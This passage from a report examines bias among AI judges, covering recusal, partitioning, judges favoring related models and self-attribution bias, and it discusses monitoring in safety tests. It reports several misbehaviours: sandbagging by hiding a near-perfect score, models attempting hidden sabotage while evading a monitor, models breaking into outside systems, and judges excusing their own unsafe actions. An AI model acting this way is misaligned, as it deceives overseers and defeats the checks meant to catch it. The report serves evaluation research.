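The argument isn't conclusive. Reviewers could see the authors' names, and a co-author's co-author may be a friend or a former classmate. The largest gap was also between co-authors and everyone else, which is where nepotism should be strongest. The data can't show which reviewers were right, either. Close reviewers may have overlooked flaws, or distant ones may have rejected sound work because they didn't understand it.

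Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban on co-authors would miss. The published average and spread of the distances imply that past co-authors wrote about 8% of the reviews and reviewers at distance 2 wrote about 24%. A ban would remove the 8% from the most favorable group. It would leave the 24% from reviewers at distance 2, who were also more favorable than average outsiders, by 0.09 points of the full 0.23-point gap. Extending the ban to distance 2 would disqualify about a third of the reviewers, many of them presumably among the best qualified.

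Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks instead of relying on recusal alone.

### Keeping reviewers away from their own competition

Recusal for personal ties also does nothing about reviewers who compete with the people they review. At a large conference, that could be nearly every reviewer. A method called partitioning lets them keep reviewing without judging their competitors. The organizer divides the participants into two groups, and each person reviews only work from the other group. The organizer then ranks each group separately and accepts the best from each, so a low score for someone else can't improve a reviewer's own chances. Margalit and colleagues suggest this as one measure for leaderboards on which AI models score each other.

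But partitioning can rule out the best reviewer for a paper, who may be in the same group as its author. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) calculated how much expertise is lost this way. They start from a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each reviewer and paper, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits. The organizer would normally choose the assignment with the highest total score. The loss is the share of that total that the organizer gives up by partitioning.

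A small case shows why there is sometimes a price however carefully the organizer chooses the groups. Suppose Ana is the only person qualified to review Ben's paper, Ben is the only one qualified to review Chloe's, and Chloe is the only one qualified to review Ana's. Any division into two groups puts two of the three together, so one of the good matches is lost and two-thirds remain. When each paper needs k reviews, the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

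(k + 1) / (2k + 1)

of the original total. That is two-thirds for one review per paper and 57% for three. Dividing people at random keeps at least half on average, because any good pair has a slightly better than even chance of ending up in different groups.

The loss at a real conference can be much smaller than in the worst case. Dhull and colleagues tested their methods on data from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, with three reviews per paper and at most six per reviewer. A random division lost 16.8% of the total similarity between reviewers and papers, and a carefully chosen one lost 11.7%.

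Much of the difficulty came from people with many papers. Co-authors have to be in the same group as each other and as their other co-authors, so a few prolific authors can force a large part of the conference into one group. When the researchers removed the 53 reviewers with more than three papers each, only 2.2% of the total, the loss fell to 8.9%. The groups also became almost equal in size, differing by one paper instead of 109.

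An organizer can avoid the loss of expertise entirely by using more groups. If each person submits one paper and each paper gets k reviews, 2k + 1 groups are enough to keep all the best matches, so seven groups are enough for three reviews per paper. But each group has its own ranking and its own share of acceptances, so a good paper in a strong group may be rejected while a weaker paper in another group is accepted. This was a minor problem with two groups at the 2018 conference, where both contained similar proportions of accepted and rejected papers.

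The similarity scores, which fell by 9% to 12%, predict how well a reviewer fits a paper. The study did not test whether the reviews themselves suffered, so the decisions would not necessarily be worse by the same amount. Partitioning deals only with competition. A reviewer in one group can still favor a former student in the other, so the organizer would also have to recuse people with close ties, which would leave fewer good matches.

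## Excluding related AI judges from a panel

A research funder that excludes an expert may have nobody else who knows the subject. But someone evaluating AI models can usually replace a judge within minutes, and can run every judge on every answer. Researchers still disagree about what to do with a judge related to a model it evaluates.

Dietz and colleagues would leave out a related judge's vote. They also suggest reserving one model family for judging and never using it in a system under test, though they warn that overlapping training data could preserve the bias. Awuni and colleagues would keep related judges but balance the panel so that no candidate's family dominates the judging. Others would keep the judge and correct its scores. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimates how large the correction should be, and *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network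 to make the correction automatically. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) chose the judge whose scores best matched people's, even though that judge came from the same company as several of the models it judged.

### How much the panel's makeup matters

In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, four judges from four families compared every pair of candidate families. For any pair, one judge was related to each candidate and two were related to neither, so equal favoritism would cancel out. When the panel instead had one judge related to one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

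Kinship doesn't explain all of these changes. A panel with only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, which looks like extreme favoritism. But the Gemma judge picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, regardless of content, its two verdicts conflict with probability

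q² + (1 − q)²

A conflict rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, so the Gemma panel's verdicts mostly depended on the order of the answers. The 18.5% figure probably also includes some ordinary disagreement, and there is no answer key to show which panel was right.

Changed outcomes can also cancel out in a leaderboard's totals, but the gaps between models are small. The median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 percentage points. If a different panel turned 10% of a model's comparisons from losses into wins and 8.5% from wins into losses, the model's win rate would rise by 1.5 points, more than that gap.

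### How recusal can reward a strict judge

If each judge skips its own answer, a different set of judges scores each answer, which can be unfair even when no judge favors itself. Suppose models A, B and C each write an answer that deserves a 7, and each also serves as a judge. A adds half a point to every score, B is accurate, and C takes off half a point.

| | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
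|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Score from B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Score from C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Average if each judge skips its own answer | 6.75 | 7.0 | 7.25 |
| Average of all three judges | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of all three if each also adds 0.3 to its own answer | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

With recusal, C's answer wins because it is the only one that C doesn't judge. Without recusal, all three answers tie, even if every judge gives its own answer an extra 0.3 points. A developer could exploit recusal by training its model to judge harshly.

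The tie depends on the judges favoring themselves equally. Suppose instead that they are almost equally lenient, at +0.1, 0 and −0.1, but A adds 0.9 points to its own answer and the others add nothing to theirs. Without recusal, the answers score 7.3, 7.0 and 7.0, so A wins undeservedly. With recusal, they score 6.95, 7.0 and 7.05, which is much closer to their true quality.

In general, if n candidates judge one another, recusal creates a false gap between two equal answers i and j of

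(l_j − l_i) / (n − 1)

where l is each judge's leniency. Keeping all the votes creates a false gap of

(s_i − s_j) / n

where s is what each judge adds to its own answer. So recusal is the fairer choice when judges differ more in how much they favor themselves than in how strict they are. Both gaps shrink as the panel grows.

An evaluator can also keep recusal and correct for how strict each judge is. One way is to compare two answers using only the judges that scored both. In the first example, C gave A's and B's answers 6.5 each, so they tie. With more judges, a regression can estimate each judge's leniency and each answer's quality. Subtracting each judge's average score would not be enough, because the model that writes the best answers scores only weaker ones when it skips its own, so its average would be low even if it were fair.

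Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because a lenient judge can't give out more points than a strict one. Recusal may also be most useful in these comparisons, because Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored them separately.

The simplest solution is to use a fixed panel of judges from unrelated model families. If the same judges score every answer, their strictness affects all candidates equally. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior in another, took this approach. It used models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek in the conversations, then averaged the scores given by GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3, whose families had no other role in the study.

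Some evaluators can't exclude related judges. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose answers and verdicts both came from GPT models. The company's infrastructure gave it access only to OpenAI models, so it could not have an Anthropic or Google model check the production data. Instead, the researchers had two newer GPT models redo 1,000 of the verdicts. This can show whether a verdict depends on the judge's model generation, but not whether it depends on the model family.

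### Outside judges often make the same mistakes

An outside judge has no known tie to the candidate, but it may not add an independent opinion to the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent opinions a panel contains. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

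The number of effective votes is calculated as follows:

1. List the items that each judge got wrong.
2. For every pair of judges, calculate the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they were wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors were unrelated.
3. Average the correlations over all 36 pairs to get φ.
4. For a panel of k judges, calculate

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of independent votes a nine-judge panel is worth falls from nine to one as the judges' errors go from unrelated to identical. The measured average correlation between judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

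The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although an evaluator needs an answer key to know which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The judges' families explained little of this overlap. Their errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.93.

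Some of the overlap comes from ambiguous sentences, where people also disagree and the "correct" answer is only the most popular one. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes. A more important limitation is that the judges in these tests weren't evaluating other models' work, so the results can't show whether an outside judge shares a related judge's preference for a particular candidate.

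The same formula suggests that a large panel loses little information when related judges are excluded. If the average correlation stays at 0.391, dropping two of nine judges lowers the effective votes from 2.18 to 2.09, while dropping one of three lowers them from 1.68 to 1.44. Excluding related judges won't protect against errors that the remaining judges share.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found a similar overlap between a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. Their error consistency was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means they share errors no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. A second Qwen judge, of a different size, differed more from the first in its errors than the Gemma judge did.

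The study by Goel and colleagues suggested that errors a judge shares with a candidate also matter. Kuai and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.5 between shared mistakes and undeserved approval on multiple-choice questions, and 0.45 on mathematics problems. Recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models were among those with significantly linked errors, and a rule based on lineage would miss those links.

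### Outside models as auditors

An outside model can also audit a related judge's reasoning instead of replacing the judge. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the auditor should come from a different model family. They gave Qwen2.5-72B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option. A second model then saw the question, the hint and Qwen's reasoning, and gave the final answer.

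The table shows how often the final answer was correct. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published results for the four kinds of hint.

| Model giving the final answer | Claimed majority | Claimed experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, auditing the smaller Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 80.7% |
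| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a model family is not enough, mainly because GPT-4o did better than the all-Qwen chain on three of the four hints. But the other four outside auditors did worse on average than the all-Qwen chain. When the hint claimed a majority, those four also did worse than Qwen with no auditor. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the all-Qwen chain starts with a smaller model, and each figure for a hint type is based on only 200 questions.

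A model that judges well on its own won't necessarily audit another judge well. With the claimed-majority hint, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own but only 40% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning, even though Qwen was right 83% of the time.

Being different from the judge didn't make a model a better auditor either. In responses to a few probe questions, Kimi behaved least like the other models, while GPT-4o was about as close to Qwen as models from one family are to each other. Choosing auditors by how differently they behaved and how well they resisted the hints on their own gave 66.0% accuracy. Also using the results of trial audits raised accuracy to 88.4% on new questions, compared with 80.5% without an auditor. An evaluator therefore learns more from trying out an auditor on the task than from checking which company made it.

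Two studies of other kinds of auditing lend some support to using unrelated judges. In *CrossAudit* (2026), a Claude model and a GPT model checked the same research project against the same rulebook. The Claude auditor read one rule by its intent, as the test material's author had, and raised no objection, while the GPT auditor enforced the rule as written. The GPT auditor also raised 113 objections, compared with Claude's 63, and blocked all 30 submissions, yet under strict scoring the two differed by only one of the 43 defects. One run of one pair of models can't show whether the difference came from the model family.

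*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested how many faults in code an auditor could find in eight readings. An auditor from the same company as the model that wrote the code found 12.7 percentage points fewer than an auditor from another company (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 25.0). But the same-company auditor ran with its randomness set to zero, so its eight readings were nearly identical and the later ones added little. This difference may explain much of the gap.

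### When the best judge is a relative

Excluding a related judge does more harm when that judge is better than the alternatives. Bloom is Anthropic's tool for testing how often models show a chosen behavior, such as flattery. It generates conversations, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. To choose a judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Both are Anthropic models, so a rule against using them to judge other Claude models would have left only judges whose scores correlated less with the human scores.

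The gap may overstate how much better the Claude judges were. The researchers had refined the judging prompt by studying these two models' errors, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the models. A fair comparison would also refine the prompt for each outside judge. The sample was also small. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet.

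A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores even if the judge favors related models. For example, a judge could lower the misbehavior score of every Claude conversation by one point and still rank the conversations in nearly the same order as people do. An evaluator who chooses a judge for its accuracy therefore also has to measure its bias toward related models.

Whether a less accurate outside judge is preferable to a related one depends partly on how many verdicts the evaluator will average. Suppose the related judge scores a related model's answers 0.3 points too high, with a random error of about 1 point. The outside judge has no such bias, but its random error is about 2 points. On a single answer, the related judge is better, because its typical total error is about 1.04 points, compared with 2 for the outside judge. Averaged over 400 answers, the random errors shrink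 to about 0.05 and 0.1 points, but the 0.3-point bias remains, so the outside judge is better.

Leaderboards average many verdicts, so a noisier, unrelated judge is often acceptable, but only if its errors are random. If it regularly misses what makes the strongest answers better, averaging more verdicts won't correct the error.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows one way to use a weaker judge that is unrelated to the candidates. The paper tests models on questions about Indian financial regulation. In a pilot, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the 12 candidates. The researchers then used phi4-mini, a small model unrelated to any of them, as a judge. The two judges agreed on 79.9% of the 874 answers both had marked. Because either could be wrong when they disagreed, the researchers also had people check verdicts instead of treating phi4-mini's as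 final.

### Can a judge recuse itself?

Some models recuse themselves without being told to. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models choices in which one option was labeled as their own, such as several equally good abstracts for a research paper. Claude Sonnet 4 favored its own option less often when it had more room to reason, with the biggest drop between medium and high reasoning effort. The drop occurred because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly among the options.

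This is encouraging, but it covers one model in a test where the conflict was easy to see. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the results, so one Claude model decided whether another had favored itself.

In a blind evaluation, no label identifies a judge's conflict of interest, and Mahbub and Feng's tests showed that some judges rarely recognize their own text. A judge is even less likely to detect that a candidate was trained on its outputs, especially if the candidate is newer than the judge.

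More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce bias when there is no label. Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether answers followed simple instructions, using different levels of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92%. But it went from being about as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models (a ratio of 0.98) to being about 1.6 times as likely. The uncertainty is too large to show that reasoning made the bias worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Reasoning may help only when the judge has been told about the conflict.

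Voluntary recusal also leaves gaps in the scores. If only some judges decline, or decline only some cases, candidates again face different judges, some stricter than others. The reason for a refusal may be unclear too. *Audit tools of the trade* first used Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge, but replaced it because it refused to judge so many of the conversations. An evaluator who counted every refusal as a recusal would misread such cases.

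Evaluators can apply a recusal rule themselves, so a judge's refusal over a conflict is best treated as a warning to record.

### Correcting scores instead of excluding judges

Correction keeps every judge on the panel but needs a standard to correct toward. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues uses outside ratings, while UDA, which has no outside ratings, uses the judges' own consensus.

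It starts with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win against a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than a win against a weak one. After judge k compares answers from models i and j, model i's rating changes as follows:

R_i ← R_i + K · (r − p)

Here r is 1 if model i won and 0 if it lost, p is its chance of winning, predicted from the current ratings, and K sets how much one result counts. If two models have equal ratings, p = 0.5, so with K = 32 the winner gains 16 points.

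For each comparison, UDA uses a small network to change K and soften the result r, based on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ratings.

Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterward, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation with human rankings also rose, from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. This is better evidence of fairness than the narrower range, which isn't evidence by itself because the network was trained to make the judges agree.

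Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias most of the judges share and may make an unusually accurate judge worse, so the makeup of the panel matters here too. Three of the ten judges were GLM models from Zhipu AI, where the lead researcher was an intern. If GLM judges favor one another, the consensus will include some of that favoritism.

The weighting method of Kuai and colleagues is closer to partial recusal. In their test with three judges, a simple majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone raised this to 88.1%, and also reducing the weight of judges with shared mistakes raised it to 88.2%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. The penalty for shared mistakes might matter more on a larger panel, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

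### Do detailed criteria make exclusion unnecessary?

A rubric leaves the judge less discretion by breaking a judgment into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer avoids commas or tells a patient to seek emergency care. Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favor their own answers even on questions that a program can settle, so using a rubric does not remove the reason for recusal. Rubrics led to less self-preference than pairwise comparisons did, but not clearly less than asking for a single overall score.

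On the coding tasks, the effect also extended to related models. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failed attempts by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as those by unrelated models, and gpt-oss-120b was about 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed attempts. Excluding only the model that wrote the code would still have allowed either of these models to judge the other.

On the medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that described a fault than for those that described a merit, and stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. On the simple instructions, removing the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. In a medical test, though, doing so could also remove some of the criteria that matter most to patients.

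Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote by five judges from five families, including the model that wrote the answer. On the coding tasks, this lowered GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2, meaning the panel passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

They say that including accurate judges matters more for this reduction than including many model families. The regression they cite is weak support for this claim, because it predicts the average self-preference of the individual judges, not that of the panel's vote, and it links higher accuracy to *more* self-preference.

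GPT-5's own vote can't explain all of the remaining ratio of 4.2. A majority of five needs three votes, so at least two other judges must have passed each failure that the panel missed. Part of the ratio is probably due to GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot, since the panel passed the failures of the weaker Gemma and Llama models less than half as often as those of unrelated models. The judges also shared some errors. Even on tests that every model's code had failed, they agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to pass.

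Excluding GPT-5 from its own cases could therefore have changed the result only when exactly two of the other four judges had been fooled. If three or four had been fooled, the evaluator would have needed a different kind of check, such as running the code.

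## Developers' own models as judges in training and safety testing

In training and safety testing, a developer's judge is often another of its own models, and sometimes it is the model under test.

### Why mistakes matter more here

A leaderboard only has to rank models correctly, and the ranking may still be right if a judge overlooks the same fault in every model. A safety test measures whether a model did the right thing in a given situation, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), so a judge that is equally lenient with every model gives wrong results for all of them. Anthropic uses safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

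Training can also amplify a judge's errors, because it makes a model do more of whatever the judge rewards. For example, a judge might accept the claim "I ran the tests and they passed" without checking that any tests ran. On a leaderboard, it would overrate the few answers that make this claim falsely, but in training it would reward them, so the false claim would become more common. A judge from the model's own family may be especially likely to overlook the model's existing habits, as the experiments on preference leakage suggest.

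Developers still have practical reasons to use their own models. Their strongest judge is usually one they built, as it was for Bloom, and there is far too much text for people to read. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would need about 77 years to review them at one minute each.

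### Does Claude favor Claude?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's safety tests, acknowledges that a Claude judge might go easy on a model it recognizes as itself or a relative. The company tested for this as follows:

1. A weaker model produced transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user.
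2. A Claude judge scored how safe the agent's behavior was.
3. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model.
4. The researchers measured how much more lenient the judge was when the prompt named Claude.

In reality, all the transcripts came from a small Haiku-class model that was not among the judges, so no judge graded its own work.

Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favored transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when reminded in its instructions that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favored them in three of the four versions of the test, but less than Haiku did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favored them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

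*The Quiet Bundling* describes a small experiment in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company.

These results suggest that the word "Claude" has little effect on the stronger Claude judges. They are much weaker evidence about favoritism in general, because a judge that favors a Claude-like style would do so under both labels, just as the judges in the medical rankings favored their own answers with or without names. To detect that bias, Anthropic would have to compare the judges' scores for transcripts from several model families with human scores for the same behavior.

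The test also has no unlabeled condition, so it can't separate favor toward Claude from harshness toward other models. And a capable judge may not believe the label. According to *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the same system card, Anthropic had models write fake user messages and then try to tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, while Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing. If Mythos Preview noticed that the agent transcripts were artificial, it may have paid less attention to who had supposedly written them.

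### When the action appears as the judge's own

A judge can also infer who acted from the layout of a conversation. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models are more lenient toward an action that appears in one of their own turns. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions in three formats:

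- **Fresh context:** the action appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. In a fresh context, the judge rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the judge rated its own patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same turn. Its ratings rose most for the failing patches, so it became worse at telling them from working ones.

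The researchers also planted comments in the code instructing the model to do something unsafe, such as leaving a database open to attack, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. In one setting, the judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own work.

In a simulation where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

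To test whether any model gives higher ratings when the request comes as a follow-up question, Khullar and colleagues put other models' work in the judge's earlier turn. The bias was much weaker and often disappeared, so the format alone can't explain it. It did persist, however, in 200 prepared scenarios involving phishing emails, fake virus warnings and similar situations, where judges underrated the risk of actions they had not generated. But when rating the harmfulness of essays written by others, seven of the ten models were harsher if the essay appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of ten.

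This problem is easy to overlook because a developer would normally test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. On patches by another model, the judge still ranked about 99% of pairs correctly in the previous-turn and same-turn formats. It would therefore look reliable in testing but do worse when judging its own work.

A test that only varies the stated author would also miss most of the problem. In a fresh context, telling the judge that it or another model had written an unsafe patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Presenting the patch as the judge's own earlier turn had a much larger effect. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

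All these tasks were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many steps, where an agent's earlier actions might influence its judgment more, or might matter less because they are further back in the conversation.

### What a fresh context can and can't fix

Moving the action into a new conversation is a milder remedy than recusal, because the developer keeps the same judge and removes only the cue that makes the action look like the judge's own. The main drawback is extra computing time, since the model has to start again in a new conversation, whereas a follow-up question reuses work it has already done.

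A model that judges its own work in a fresh context can still repeat its original mistake. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete files the user needed because it interpreted "tidy" as permission to delete. In a new conversation, the same model may interpret the request the same way and rate the deletion as safe. It may also still favor its own style. A different model is more likely to notice the mistake, though outside judges share many errors with the models they judge.

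*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that asks Claude after each reply, within the original conversation, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude names the kind of harm, gives a priority for human review, and explains its assessment in one sentence. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. But since June 2026, Anthropic has also used the self-assessments to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found.

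O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment is circular. If a user has manipulated Claude into helping with something harmful, the manipulation is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. A separate classifier can be less capable, but it is more isolated from whatever persuaded Claude. O'Shei expects developers to keep both kinds of check.

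Anthropic uses Claude's self-assessment as one layer of evaluation among several. If Claude's flags only add to those from other systems, a lenient self-assessment leaves the developer no worse off than having none, as long as nobody takes the absence of a flag as proof of safety. Excluding Claude from this role would lose real detections. The conflict of interest becomes serious when a model can be cleared just because the judge didn't flag it.

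### Claude models grading Claude models

Besides detecting misuse, Claude models score Anthropic's automated audits of how new Claude models behave, and monitor those models in sabotage tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. One natural objection is that a fault shared by all Claude models could go undetected at every stage.

One check in the Mythos Preview system card shows where leniency would do the most harm. To find out whether the model had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts, some from a version of the model trained without the usual safety behavior. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts or excerpts that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for anything else concerning.

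One of the 20 showed possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the test's hidden answers and used them to build several solutions that were more accurate than they should have been. It then submitted one of the less accurate ones because a near-perfect score might look suspicious.

The low thresholds are a sensible safeguard, because a judge has to miss the signs almost entirely before a transcript goes unreviewed. But researchers who read only the flagged transcripts can find the judge's false alarms and not its misses. An average bias of 0.2 points could come from scoring one transcript in ten 2 points too low, which is enough to keep some of them from being flagged when they should be. To estimate the misses, researchers could read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 100 and found no problems, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rest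 had any, but that could still be almost 30 transcripts.

As another safeguard, developers can test the judge on cases where they know the answer. In SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The researchers know whether the side task succeeded, so they can count the successes the monitor missed. The monitor was based on Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 was also the model under test and reasoned at maximum effort, it attempted the side task in over 90% of runs but never completed one undetected.

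A model can catch its own misconduct when the evidence is clear. This was an easy case because Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt in its reasoning, where the monitor could read it. Mythos Preview mentioned it less and succeeded undetected about 4% to 5% of the time. Without a monitor from another company for comparison, we can't tell whether the monitor missed any of these cases because it favored a model from its own family.

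In at least one test of Claude, on political bias, Anthropic used an outside judge. It had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts to check the Claude graders, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, which is related to neither. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. The judges therefore disagreed at least partly because they applied different standards, and replacing Claude with GPT-5 would not have made the results more accurate in those cases.

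Outsiders also depend on how clearly a developer reports its judges' verdicts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model flagged 43% of audit transcripts as cases where the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. cheema argues that the card's wording leaves the true frequency unclear and that it offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior. Using a judge from another company would not resolve this complaint, because it concerns the reporting rather than the judge's relationship to the model.

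### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and Anthropic compared the same four OpenAI models with Claude.

OpenAI used an automated grader when it tested models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The test had 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The two Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but researchers who read a large selection of the failures concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. These errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

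The grader typically went wrong when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it outright. In one prompt, a landlord who despised old and disabled people asked how to hide this from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 declined to give advice on discrimination, and the grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and said the landlord had to apply them equally to everyone. The grader counted this as a failure, although Opus 4 had not helped the landlord discriminate.

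The examples suggest that the grader was poor at recognizing a style of refusal that Claude used more often. This is a simpler explanation than bias against a competitor, which an outsider who saw only the scores might suspect. The effect on Claude's score was the same either way. OpenAI's correction is more credible because it favored a competitor.

OpenAI's scoring method probably made the errors more damaging, because it averaged only the 10% of results that the grader rated most harmful. Suppose a model responds safely to all 1,200 prompts, but the grader wrongly marks 60 responses (5%) as completely harmful. If the score covers the worst 120 results overall, those 60 mistakes make up half of them, and the model scores 0.5 instead of a perfect 1. Safety tests often focus on the worst cases for good reason, but this also gives more weight to safe responses that the judge wrongly marked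 as harmful.

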